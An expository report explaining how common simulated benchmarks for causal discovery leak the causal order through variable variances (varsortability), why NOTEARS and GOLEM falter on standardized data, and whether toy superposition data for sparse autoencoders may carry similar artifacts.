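# Varsortability and scale artifacts in simulated benchmarks for causal discovery and interpretability

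## How causal graphs and superposed features are simulated

Causal discovery is a branch of statistics and machine learning that aims to infer, from a table of measurements, which variables cause which others. Researchers mostly test their methods on artificial data, where they know the right answer. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a flaw in the usual way of making such data. Variables further down the causal chain tend to vary more, so sorting the columns by variance can recover much of the answer. Varsortability is their term for how closely the order by variance matches the causal order. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal signals stand for, also test their tools on artificial data, which could have a similar flaw.

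Scientists can look for causes by changing one variable and watching the others, but such experiments are often too expensive, impossible or unethical. Causal discovery is meant for those cases, where nobody has an answer to check a method against. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* that researchers simulate data because few real datasets have an underlying model that is known with high confidence. A well-known exception is a set of 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells, for which biologists accept a network of 20 causal links based on experiments. It is a common benchmark, but one network of 11 variables is not enough to determine which of dozens of methods is best.

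The problem is worse in interpretability, because a language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and no one has a record of which concepts it contains. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) could not settle on one definition of a "feature" and worked with three candidates. They had no true features to compare against, so they made synthetic data. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers can still compute the true quality of sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool, only on synthetic models.

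### Causal graphs and the linear additive noise model

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, where following the arrows never leads back to the start. For example, rainfall might affect both soil moisture and crop disease, which each affect the harvest. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables downstream of it are its descendants. A causal order lists every variable after its causes. Here rainfall must come first and the harvest last, but soil moisture and disease can each precede the other, so this DAG has two causal orders.

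The graph alone produces no numbers. For those, most of the literature uses an additive noise model (ANM), in which each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. In the linear version the function is a weighted sum, and one line describes the whole system:

X = WᵀX + N

X is the vector of variables and N is the vector of noise terms. The entry of W in row k and column j is the weight of the arrow from variable k to variable j, or zero if there is no arrow. With two variables and one arrow A → B, the equation becomes A = N_A and B = wA + N_B.

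A DAG implies certain independences among its variables. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but once B is fixed, A carries no further information about C. The reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C imply the same thing. In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent to begin with and generally become dependent once B is fixed. The two chains and the fork form a Markov equivalence class (MEC), a set of DAGs that imply the same conditional independences and that independence tests therefore cannot distinguish.

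A graph is identifiable, under some set of assumptions, if no other graph that meets them could have produced the same distribution. The standard assumptions are the Markov assumption, that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and faithfulness, that the data contain no other independences, such as those that arise when two causal paths cancel exactly. Together they identify the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. Identifying a single graph requires further assumptions, and Reisach and colleagues list the known options in their 2021 paper. Linear models with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes are fully identifiable, as are models with strictly non-linear functions. Linear Gaussian models are identifiable if all the noise variances are equal or known, but this result fails if a variable is rescaled by an unknown factor.

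That leaves linear models with Gaussian noise of unequal, unknown variance. Every such model A → B has an equivalent model B → A, with a different weight and different noise variances, that generates the same data distribution. Even a perfect method with unlimited samples should therefore identify only the equivalence class, so a method that reliably orients the remaining arrows must be using some other information.

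### The standard recipe for simulated causal data

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced a learner, NOTEARS, that finds a DAG by continuous optimization, and tested it on a simulation design that later papers copied with small changes. In the form that the 2021 varsortability paper used, it goes like this:

1. Draw an undirected random graph over d variables. In an Erdős–Rényi (ER) graph every pair of variables has the same chance of a link. In a scale-free (SF) graph variables join one at a time and attach preferentially to those that already have many links, which produces a few heavily connected hubs. "ER-2" means 2d links in total, so with 50 variables about 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs have one.
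2. Turn the links into arrows. For ER graphs, put the variables in a random order and point every link from the earlier to the later one, which rules out loops.
3. Give each arrow a weight from Unif(±(0.5, 2)), meaning any value between 0.5 and 2 in size, positive or negative with equal chance.
4. Choose a noise family, typically Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel, and give each variable a noise standard deviation from Unif(0.5, 2).
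5. Draw the noise and solve for the variables, X = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹N. Repeat for as many rows as the dataset needs, often 1,000.

The matrix inverse in step 5 is equivalent to computing the variables one at a time in causal order. For example, if a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ has weights 1.5 and −0.8, and the noise for one row is 0.4, −0.5 and 1.0, then X₁ = 0.4, X₂ = 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, and X₃ = −0.8 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.92. A discovery method receives a thousand such rows and has to return the two arrows.

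The random order in step 2 is a precaution. Without it, causes would always sit in lower-numbered columns than their effects, and a method could score well by using the column numbers. Simulator authors noticed that leak from the beginning. This report is about the less obvious leaks that come from steps 3 and 4.

The reasons for those numbers are mostly practical. Weights stay away from zero because an arrow with almost no effect would be nearly undetectable and close to violating faithfulness. The upper limit of 2 has no comparable justification and varies between papers. The GOLEM paper, *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (2020), kept weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value and fixed the Gaussian noise variance at 1 for every variable. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) used an upper limit of 1.5. By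 default, *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) draws positive weights between 1 and 3, divides each variable's incoming weights by their sum, and uses noise scales between 0 and 0.5. All of these are linear Gaussian ANMs or close relatives, and no theorem gives a reason to choose one over another. Reisach and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the ANM literature has concentrated on the noise distributions and left the remaining parameters to convention, although every choice is an assumption about the process that generated the data.

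### Scoring an estimated graph

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn the estimate into the true graph. If the truth is A → B → C and a method returns A → B, C → B and A → C, one must reverse C → B and delete A → C, so the SHD is 2. Lower is better, but a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the immune-cell data, Zheng and colleagues reported an SHD of 22 both for NOTEARS, which drew 16 arrows, and for a greedy search that drew 17. An empty graph would have scored 20, because the accepted network has 20 arrows.

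SHD counts all wrong arrows equally, which makes little sense if the graph is meant to predict the effects of interventions. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) proposed counting wrong predictions instead. An analyst can use a graph to estimate how setting X affects Y by adjusting for X's parents, which means measuring how Y varies with X among cases where the parents have the same values, then averaging over those values. If Y is a parent of X in the graph, the analyst concludes that setting X has no effect on Y. SID is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which this procedure, run on the estimated graph, can give a wrong answer under some distribution compatible with the true graph.

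The paper's example has five variables. X₁ causes X₂, and both cause each of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One estimate adds a superfluous arrow Y₁ → Y₂. Its SHD is 1 and its SID is 0, since also adjusting for Y₁ changes no prediction. A second estimate's only error is reversing the arrow between X₁ and X₂. Its SHD is also 1, but its SID is 8. Six of the wrong predictions are about the three Ys, because the analyst no longer adjusts for X₁ when estimating the effects of X₂ on them and wrongly adjusts for X₂ when estimating the effects of X₁. The other two are the effects of X₁ and X₂ on each other. Eight is the highest SID that a single wrong arrow can produce among five variables.

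SID is not symmetric, and *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives an example in which even the average of the two directions violates the triangle inequality, so it is safer to use SID for ranking estimates of one true graph than as a general distance between graphs. More importantly here, SID is zero exactly when the estimate contains every true arrow, however many false ones it also contains. Someone who knew only the causal order of 50 variables could draw an arrow from each variable to every later one and get a perfect SID of 0. If the true graph had 100 arrows, the same estimate would have an SHD of 1,125. A method can therefore do well on SID mostly by recovering the causal order, so any clue to that order in simulated data helps a great deal. A good SHD also requires finding the individual arrows, but once the order is known, this can be done by regressing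 each variable on the ones before it.

### Features, superposition and the toy generator

In interpretability benchmarks, the ground truth is a list of directions. A neural network layer turns each input into a vector of activations. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in that vector space that represents one property of the input, such as a curve in a vision model or a reference to a particular famous person in a language model. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active.

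A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more than n features along directions that are not quite orthogonal, so the features interfere with one another. For example, five directions spaced evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, its neighbour appears to be active at a strength of 0.31. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, such interference is rare and the network can tolerate it. The 2022 paper showed this in experiments on very small networks. With dense features, a network represented only as many as it had dimensions, and it represented more as the features became sparser. The paper makes only cautious claims about how far these results carry over to real networks.

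Elhage and colleagues generated the features and let a network choose the directions. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and a small network learned to squeeze the whole list into fewer dimensions and rebuild it. A footnote describes the uniform distribution as an arbitrary choice and mentions exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural. In the same year Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* removed the network and drew the directions as well, at random from a sphere, with twice as many features as dimensions. (Conjecture is an AI safety company.) That made the full answer known by construction. The generator now in common use has this form:

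x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, a unit vector. The on/off variable bᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a positive magnitude. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and took the magnitudes from a log-normal distribution. In the simpler of their two settings, they switched each feature on with probability 0.00625, so an average sample has 20 active features.

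For example, three features in a plane could have directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). With magnitudes of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, they produce x = (0.55, 0.43). The method under test receives only x, which does not determine the magnitudes. Because the three directions sum to zero, magnitudes of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 give the same point.

### Sparse autoencoders

The method under test is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, called latents. It has two parts. The encoder computes latent activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, and that column is the SAE's estimate of a feature direction. There are typically many more latents than dimensions, 16 to 64 times as many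 in common practice. Training minimizes the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latent activations, weighted by λ. In the plane example, the penalty is lower for the two-feature explanation, whose magnitudes sum to 1.3, than for the three-feature one, whose magnitudes sum to 1.9. Several newer designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

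The true features do not appear in this objective. Researchers hope that an SAE forced to rebuild activations from few parts will learn the parts that generated them, and Conjecture's researchers said they were mildly surprised when it did. They measured success by finding each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averaging these maxima. Recovery was good over a nearly tenfold range of λ, and with up to eight times as many latents as true features. When λ was too small, reconstruction was accurate but the learned directions matched the true ones poorly. Results on a small language model differed enough from the toy results that the researchers planned to change the toy data until the two agreed, in effect tuning the simulator. Which statistics of the toy data should match, and how closely, has been an open problem since.

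### What a simulator's settings can give away

Both simulators draw a hidden answer and some numerical settings at random, then give the method under test only the resulting data. The settings can make the answer easier to recover, although they are supposed to be neutral. Suppose the causal recipe produces A → B with weight 1.5 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on both variables. The variance of A is 1, that of B is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, and their covariance is 1.5. The twin model B → A fits the data equally well with noise of standard deviation 1.80 on B, noise of 0.55 on A, and a weight of 1.5 / 3.25 = 0.46. By the theory above, the data alone cannot distinguish the two models. But step 3 never produces a weight smaller than 0.5, so anyone who knows the recipe can reject the twin and orient the arrow correctly.

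The identifiability result still holds, because it covers every possible parameter value, while a benchmark contains only the values its simulator draws. A method can benefit from the simulator's recipe without having it built in, if it happens to favour the kind of graph that usually produces the recipe's numbers. Something like this happened in the Causality 4 Climate competition at NeurIPS, which Reisach and colleagues cite. The size of a regression coefficient was informative about whether a causal link existed, and ordinary regression on the raw data beat the purpose-built discovery algorithms.

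*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) treats toy superposition data as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data built as sparse sums of directions has little hope on a real language model. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it gives much less support to successes, which a leak in the simulator would inflate. The generator's firing probabilities, magnitudes and directions are conventions, like the edge weights between 0.5 and 2, though this resemblance does not prove that they leak information. The question for both fields is whether a method can score well by exploiting the simulator's parameter choices instead of solving the task.

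## Why variance grows along the causal order

If A is the only cause of B, the linear model gives B = wA + N_B. The noise N_B is independent of A, so the variances add up:

Var(B) = w²Var(A) + Var(N_B)

B therefore has the larger variance whenever

(1 − w²)Var(A) < Var(N_B)

If w is at least 1 in absolute value, the left side is zero or negative and the inequality always holds. If w is smaller, B inherits only part of A's variance, and B's own noise has to make up the difference. It always does when A has no causes and the two noise variances are equal, because 1 − w² is less than 1. A has more variance than B only when the arrow is weak and A's variance is large relative to that of B's noise. For example, with w = 0.5 and noise standard deviations of 2 on A and 0.5 on B, A has variance 4 and B has variance 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² = 1.25.

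The usual recipe rarely gives a cause A more variance than its effect B. Two thirds of the weights it draws are larger than 1 in size, so B has the larger variance with probability at least 2/3, whatever the noise. Reisach and colleagues derived this bound for pairs with no common ancestor and no other directed path between them, where any other parents of B can only add to its variance. If A is a root (a variable without causes) and the noise also follows the recipe, the probability is above 0.93, because A can then have the larger variance only if the weight is smaller than 1 in size and A's noise has more variance than B's.

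### Adding up the ancestors

In a larger graph, one can substitute each variable's equation into those of its effects until only noise terms remain. Every variable is then a weighted sum of its own noise and the noise of all its ancestors, and its variance is

Var(Xⱼ) = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ² Var(Nᵢ)

Here tᵢⱼ is the total effect of variable i on variable j. It is the sum, over all directed paths from i to j, of the product of the weights along each path. The total effect of a variable on itself is 1.

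Suppose A → B has weight 1.5, B → C has weight 1, and a direct arrow A → C has weight 0.8, with noise variance 1 throughout. The total effect of A on C is 0.8 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.3, so Var(C) = 2.3² + 1 + 1 = 7.29, compared with 3.25 for B and 1 for A. If the direct arrow had weight −1.5 instead, the two paths from A to C would cancel, and C would have variance 2, less than the variance of its cause B.

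Exact cancellation has probability zero when the weights are independent draws from a continuous range, because the direct weight would have to hit one particular value. Researchers defend the faithfulness assumption with the same argument. Near-cancellation does happen, but random signs make it no more common than reinforcement. Write a, b and c for the weights of A → C, A → B and B → C. The squared total effect of A on C is

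(a + bc)² = a² + b²c² + 2abc

The last term is negative as often as it is positive, so it averages to zero. Under the usual weights, w² averages 1.75, so the squared effect averages 1.75 + 1.75² = 4.81. Each additional path of k arrows adds 1.75ᵏ to the expected squared effect. Variables late in the causal order tend to have more and longer paths leading into them, so their variances tend to be larger. A few draws with large weights inflate these averages, but the geometric mean of w², which is closer to the typical growth per step, is still about 1.36.

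### Varsortability

Reisach and colleagues gave varsortability a precise formula. Let Pₖ be the set of pairs (i, j) for which a directed path of exactly k arrows leads from i to j. In a graph with d variables,

v = Σₖ Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈Pₖ inc(Var(Xᵢ), Var(Xⱼ)) / Σₖ |Pₖ|, for k = 1, …, d − 1

The function inc is 1 if the cause has the smaller variance, 0 if it has the larger one, and ½ if they are equal. A varsortability of 1 means every variable has a larger variance than all its ancestors, 0 means every variable has a smaller variance than all its ancestors, and a random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

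A pair counts once for each distinct path length, so two paths of the same length between the same variables count only once. In the triangle above, A reaches C by a path of one arrow and a path of two, so (A, C) counts twice and the total is four. With the direct weight of 0.8, all four comparisons are correct and v = 1. With −1.5, the comparison of B and C fails and v = 0.75. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) calls this version the path-length variant, to distinguish it from a simpler one that averages over arrows.

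For a complete example, take the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ with every weight equal to 1.5 and every noise variance equal to 1. Each variance is 2.25 times the previous one, plus 1:

- Var(X₁) = 1
- Var(X₂) = 2.25 × 1 + 1 = 3.25
- Var(X₃) = 2.25 × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31
- Var(X₄) = 2.25 × 8.31 + 1 = 19.70

The chain has three pairs at distance one, two at distance two and one at distance three. Variance increases in all six, so v = 6/6 = 1.

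Recording X₁ in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger and raises its variance to 10,000. The three pairs that start at X₁ are then in the wrong order, while the three among X₂, X₃ and X₄ are unaffected, so v = 3/6 = 0.5. Even switching X₁ from yards to feet, which multiplies its variance by 9, puts it above the variances of X₂ and X₃ and lowers v to 0.67.

### How strong the pattern is in common simulations

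Reisach and colleagues found that varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations. In one set of linear models with 50 variables, the average was 0.97 for the sparsest graphs, which had one arrow per variable, and almost exactly 1 for the densest. Their non-linear models had 20 variables and used random functions such as Gaussian processes and small neural networks. Averages for these models ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 depending on the type of function and graph, and one graph scored only 0.46. The pattern is probably weaker in these models because a non-linear function can flatten out, so that a lot of variation in the cause produces little in the effect.

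The pattern also appears in simulated time series. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery over time, measured an average varsortability of 0.93 among variables at the same time step. Sorting by variance gave no advantage in the variants with a trend, because trends add variance unrelated to the causal links.

How fast variance grows depends on the range of the weights and the density of the graph. In a chain whose weights are all 0.7, with noise variance 1, the variances are 1, 1.49, 1.73 and 1.85, leveling off just below 2. The differences between late variables are so small that unequal noise can easily reverse them. Reisach and colleagues tested this by using variance to decide which way the arrows of a chain point. With weights between 0.5 and 2, they got 97.5% of three-variable chains and 99.4% of ten-variable chains right. With weights between 0.5 and 0.9, the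 figures were 80% and 74%.

Small weights weaken this pattern less when variables have several parents. If the weights lie between 0.7 and 0.9, w² averages 0.64, so a single parent contributes less than its own variance, but two parents together contribute about 1.3 times the variance of one. This fits the 2021 paper's results for 1,000 simulated graphs with 30 variables and an average of two parents per variable, where variance rose quickly along the causal order even when all the weights were small.

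A suitable choice of parameters can avoid visible growth. In *Identifiability of Additive Noise Models Using Conditional Variances*, Park (2020) gave every noise term a variance of 0.75 and lowered the upper limit on the weights as the permitted number of parents increased. The variables' variances stayed between 0.75 and about 2, and he saw no pattern in them. However, even this design reveals part of the causal order. In a linear model with equal noise variances, the roots have the smallest variance, because every other variable has the same noise variance plus variance inherited from its parents.

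### Recovering the graph from variances

If varsortability is 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a valid causal order. Regressing each variable on all the earlier ones and discarding the zero coefficients then gives the arrows. In the four-variable chain, X₄ equals 1.5X₃ plus noise that is independent of X₁, X₂ and X₃, so regressing it on all three gives coefficients of 0, 0 and 1.5. In a finite sample the zeros come out as small numbers, but a sparse regression method such as the Lasso, which penalizes coefficients by their size, can set them to exactly zero. Under mild assumptions this recovers the true graph as the sample grows. Reisach and colleagues turned these two steps into a baseline called sortnregress.

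This works even for linear Gaussian models with unknown noise variances, because assuming a varsortability of 1 rules out the twin model. If Var(A) = 1 and Var(B) = 3.25, variance increases along the arrow in A → B but not in B → A. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026, *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*) treat varsortability as an ordinary identifiability assumption that tends to hold in standard benchmarks. They argue that researchers accept some assumptions and ignore others mostly by convention, and point out that faithfulness is untestable too.

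Several older identifiability theorems also rely on the scale of the variables. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that the causal graph is identifiable in linear Gaussian models with equal noise variances. The two-variable case shows why. If A → B has edge weight w and both variables have noise variance σ², then Var(A) = σ² and Var(B) = (1 + w²)σ², so the effect always has the larger variance. A model B → A with equal noise variances would make Var(A) larger than Var(B), so it cannot fit the same data. The theorem also covers noise variances that differ by known ratios.

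Their method does not rely on faithfulness. In one test they simulated X₂ = −X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + N₃, where the two paths from X₁ to X₃ cancel. Two standard methods that assume faithfulness returned X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ in all 100 runs, while a search that assumed equal noise variances found the correct graph every time. Sorting by marginal variance would not have worked, because X₂ and X₃ both have variance 2.

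*High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) extended the result to non-Gaussian noise and expressed it in terms of least squares. Its score for a candidate graph regresses each variable on its parents, divides the residual variance by that variable's true noise variance, and adds up the results. Among weights that form a DAG, only the true ones minimize this total. If the noise variances are all equal, plain squared error is enough. NOTEARS minimizes plain squared error, and the paper that introduced it cites Loh and Bühlmann's result in support.

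With unequal noise variances, plain squared error can select the wrong graph. Loh and Bühlmann give the example X₂ = −X₁/2 + N₂, with noise variances of 1 for X₁ and 1/4 for X₂. The true graph has a total error of 1.25 and the reversed graph has a total error of 1. This happens because X₁ has the larger variance, 1 compared with 0.5 for X₂. Reisach and colleagues showed that, for two variables, squared error is always lower for the arrow that points to the higher-variance variable.

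Loh and Bühlmann proved that roughly correct noise variances are enough, with a tolerance that depends on how much worse the next-best graph scores. Their guarantee is conservative. With two variables, if the noise standard deviation of the effect is half that of the cause, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 1.31, but the exact condition is a weight above 0.87. Peters and Bühlmann tested their own method on ten-variable graphs with noise variances drawn from 1 − a to 1 + a. Its performance was fairly robust to increases in a, and even at a = 0.9 it did no worse than the PC algorithm, a standard method based on conditional independence tests.

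Park's conditions are weaker and also apply to non-linear models. He showed that a graph is identifiable if the noise variances are equal or never decrease along the causal order, and more generally if certain inequalities between conditional variances hold. One version of his algorithm takes the variable with the smallest variance as the first in the order. It then computes the variance of every remaining variable given the first, takes the smallest again, and continues in this way. For two variables, his condition is the same as the inequality at the start of this section. For three or more, varsortability and Park's conditions can disagree, as Reisach and colleagues showed with two examples:

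| Graph | Noise variances of A, B, C | Marginal variances of A, B, C | Variances of B, C given A | Sorting by variance | Park's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C, weights 1 and 0.82 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 6, 5 | 2, 2.33 | Wrong order | Correct order |
| A → B with weight 1; A → C and B → C with weight 0.71 | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 7, 10.5 | 3, 2.5 | Correct order | Wrong order |

In the chain, C has a smaller marginal variance than B because the weight between them is below 1 and C has little noise. Once A is fixed, B has the smaller variance, so Park's algorithm selects it next. In the triangle, C inherits variance from A along two paths, so sorting by marginal variance puts it last. Fixing A removes that contribution, and C then has a smaller variance than its cause B.

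### Why arbitrary units break these results

Multiplying a variable by a constant leaves the causal graph, the correlations and the conditional independences unchanged, but it multiplies the variable's noise variance by the square of the constant, so equal noise variances become unequal. Methods that rely on faithfulness and scale-invariant independence tests therefore give the same answer in any units, while the variance-based results above depend on the units.

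A change of units can reverse the inferred causal direction. Suppose A → B has weight 1.5 and both noise variances are 1, so that A has variance 1 and B has variance 3.25. Multiplying A by √3.25 (about 1.80) and dividing B by the same number swaps their variances and leaves their covariance at 1.5. A model B → A with weight 1.5 and noise variances of 1 would produce the same variances and covariance. Applying Peters and Bühlmann's theorem to the rescaled data therefore gives the wrong arrow, as do least squares, Park's algorithm and sorting by variance, and more data would not help.

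Dividing every variable by its noise standard deviation would restore equal noise variances, but Peters and Bühlmann call this rescaling "fine-tuned" because it requires knowing the noise variances beforehand. In practice, whoever collects the data chooses the units, and there is no causal reason to record distances in metres rather than yards.

Shared units do not solve the problem either. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects the precision of the throw. Both distances can be in centimetres, but the player's position may vary by metres while the darts land within a few centimetres of the target, so the effect has the smaller variance. An additive noise model does not allow this kind of effect, because the cause changes the spread of the effect instead of its average. *Moment Matters* (2026) studies models in which causes affect both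 the average and the spread, and finds that the order by variance is less likely to match the causal order in these models.

Scale can sometimes be informative. Peters and Bühlmann consider equal noise variances a natural assumption for variables from a similar domain, and someone with good reason to trust a dataset's scale could use its variances. But the data alone cannot show whether the scale is meaningful, since any table of numbers can be sorted by variance. Standardization removes the scale information by giving every variable a variance of 1. All comparisons are then ties and varsortability is exactly 0.5, although the correlations between the variables remain.

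## Sorting by variance compared with NOTEARS and GOLEM

Standardization removes the order by variance, so it can test whether a method depends on that order. Reisach and colleagues ran this test on the methods that had recently scored best on simulated data, and added a baseline that gets its causal order from the variances alone. If a method only matches the baseline on raw data and does much worse on standardized data, its raw score is weak evidence that it can find causes.

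### The sortnregress baseline

The baseline is sortnregress, the sort-then-regress procedure from the previous section. The published code is about a dozen lines of Python. For each variable, it first runs an ordinary regression on the variables before it in the sorted order, then multiplies each predictor by the size of its coefficient and runs the Lasso on the result. A predictor with a coefficient near zero becomes so small that the Lasso would need a very large new coefficient to use it, which the penalty rules out. The code chooses the strength of the penalty with the Bayesian information criterion, which trades goodness of fit against the number of coefficients.

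Reisach and colleagues also ran a control called randomregress, which does the same regressions as sortnregress but orders the variables randomly. On standardized data the two methods are equivalent, because all the variances are equal up to rounding error. The gap between them on raw data therefore measures how much of the task can be solved using the variances.

To see how the gap depends on varsortability, they simulated ten-variable graphs at every level from 0 to 1. Even with weak edges (absolute weights between 0.1 and 0.5), they had to discard many highly varsortable graphs to fill the lower levels. Sortnregress improved roughly linearly with varsortability. Compared with a random order, it did significantly worse below 0.33, about the same between 0.33 and 0.66, and significantly better above 0.66. At 0.93, a typical value for common simulations, it recovered the graph almost perfectly.

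### What NOTEARS and GOLEM minimize

Older score-based methods search through graphs one change at a time. NOTEARS and GOLEM instead treat the whole matrix of edge weights W as adjustable numbers and improve them by following a gradient. This requires a smooth formula for "contains no loops", which Zheng and colleagues supplied in the paper that introduced NOTEARS. With the data in a table **X** of n rows and d columns, NOTEARS solves

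minimize (1/n)‖**X** − **X**W‖² + λ‖W‖₁ subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the mean squared error (MSE) from predicting each variable from its parents. The second is an optional penalty on the total size of the weights, which Reisach and colleagues switched off because they had enough data. The constraint h(W) = 0 holds exactly when the graph has no loops. W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. The diagonal of its k-th power contains sums over all routes of k arrows that return to their starting point, and the matrix exponential adds up these powers with decreasing factors. Without loops, only the zeroth power contributes to the trace, and it contributes d.

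For two variables with weight u on A → B and weight v on B → A, h(W) is 2cosh(uv) − 2, which is zero only if u or v is zero. If both weights are 2/3, it is about 0.20. NOTEARS starts from an empty graph and increases the penalty on a positive h(W) in stages until one of the two edges disappears.

GOLEM replaces the squared error with a Gaussian likelihood and the strict constraint with a penalty:

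minimize L(W) − log|det(I − W)| + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

The determinant term is zero whenever W is a DAG. The two versions of GOLEM differ in L, where **x**ⱼ is column j of the data and wⱼ is column j of W:

- GOLEM-EV assumes equal noise variances: L = (d/2) log‖**X** − **X**W‖²
- GOLEM-NV allows non-equal noise variances: L = ½ Σⱼ log‖**x**ⱼ − **X**wⱼ‖²

GOLEM-EV takes the logarithm of the total squared error, so without the penalties it ranks DAGs exactly as NOTEARS does. GOLEM-NV instead takes the logarithm of each variable's squared error and adds them up, so it can rank DAGs differently. Suppose A → B has weight 1 and both noise variances are 1, so Var(A) = 1, Var(B) = 2 and their covariance is 1. The true graph leaves residual variances of 1 for A and 1 for B, while the reversed graph leaves 0.5 for A and 2 for B. The totals are 2 and 2.5, so NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV score the true graph better.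 The sums of logarithms are both zero, so GOLEM-NV without its penalties scores the two graphs equally.

GOLEM-NV therefore gives both directions the same likelihood, as it should, because they are Markov-equivalent Gaussian models. A criterion that scores Markov-equivalent models equally is called score-equivalent. A change of units adds the same constant to the GOLEM-NV likelihood of every DAG, so it does not change their ranking. It would be reasonable to expect the learner not to depend on scale either.

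### Results on raw and standardized data

Reisach and colleagues simulated Erdős–Rényi graphs with two arrows per variable and scale-free graphs with two or four arrows per variable, each with 10, 30 or 50 variables. They drew weights and noise in the usual way and added a setting in which all the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Each dataset had 1,000 rows, and they repeated every setting ten times. They ran each method on the raw data and on a standardized copy, always starting the continuous learners from an empty graph.

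They compared the continuous learners with three established methods, PC, FGES and DirectLiNGAM. FGES searches greedily over equivalence classes with a score-equivalent criterion, and DirectLiNGAM exploits non-Gaussian noise. They also wrote a greedy search, MSE-GDS, which starts from an empty graph and repeatedly adds the arrow that reduces squared error the most. PC and FGES return an equivalence class, so the researchers followed earlier practice and oriented its undecided arrows to match the true graph, which favors those two methods.

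| Method | What it optimizes or tests | Effect of standardization |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | Squared error | Excellent on raw data, far worse afterwards |
| GOLEM-EV | Logarithm of total squared error | Excellent on raw data, far worse afterwards |
| MSE-GDS | Squared error, greedy search | Excellent on raw data, far worse afterwards |
| sortnregress | Order by variance | Competitive on raw data, no better than a random order afterwards |
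| GOLEM-NV, empty start | Sum of log residual variances | Improves |
| PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM | Scale-free tests or scores | None expected, by design |

On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM in both SID and SHD. This held across noise distributions, graph types and graph sizes, although DirectLiNGAM did well only with non-Gaussian noise, as its assumptions imply. The result for MSE-GDS is informative because the method uses squared error, like NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV, but no gradients or smooth acyclicity constraint. Squared error is enough to make a method depend on the scale of the data.

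With Gaussian noise of unequal variances, only the equivalence class is identifiable, so theory predicts some drop in accuracy on standardized data. A method that can no longer use the marginal variances might still find the right class and guess the remaining edge directions. To check this, Reisach and colleagues compared equivalence classes instead of single graphs on ten-variable data. On standardized data, the continuous learners failed this easier test too, including GOLEM-NV, whose criterion is score-equivalent.

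The learners' post-processing could also have caused the collapse. By convention, researchers delete every estimated weight below 0.3, then keep removing the smallest remaining weight until there are no loops. Standardization can push a weight below that threshold. For example, an arrow with weight 0.5 from a variable with variance 1 to one with variance 16 has a standardized weight of 0.125. Reisach and colleagues therefore tried thresholds orders of magnitude apart, and for SHD also chose the best threshold for each dataset in hindsight. The differences between methods hardly changed.

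Marcus Kaiser and Maksim Sipos independently reported in 2021 that NOTEARS deteriorates when its data are standardized, and illustrated the problem with a small example. Their report followed the first release of the varsortability paper, which credits it. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) later reached the same conclusion in a much larger comparison. It tested 12 algorithms on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that broke the methods' assumptions in eight ways, including measurement error, missing data and hidden common causes. Continuous-optimization methods were robust to the common violations except for a change of scale, which the researchers tested by standardizing the data.

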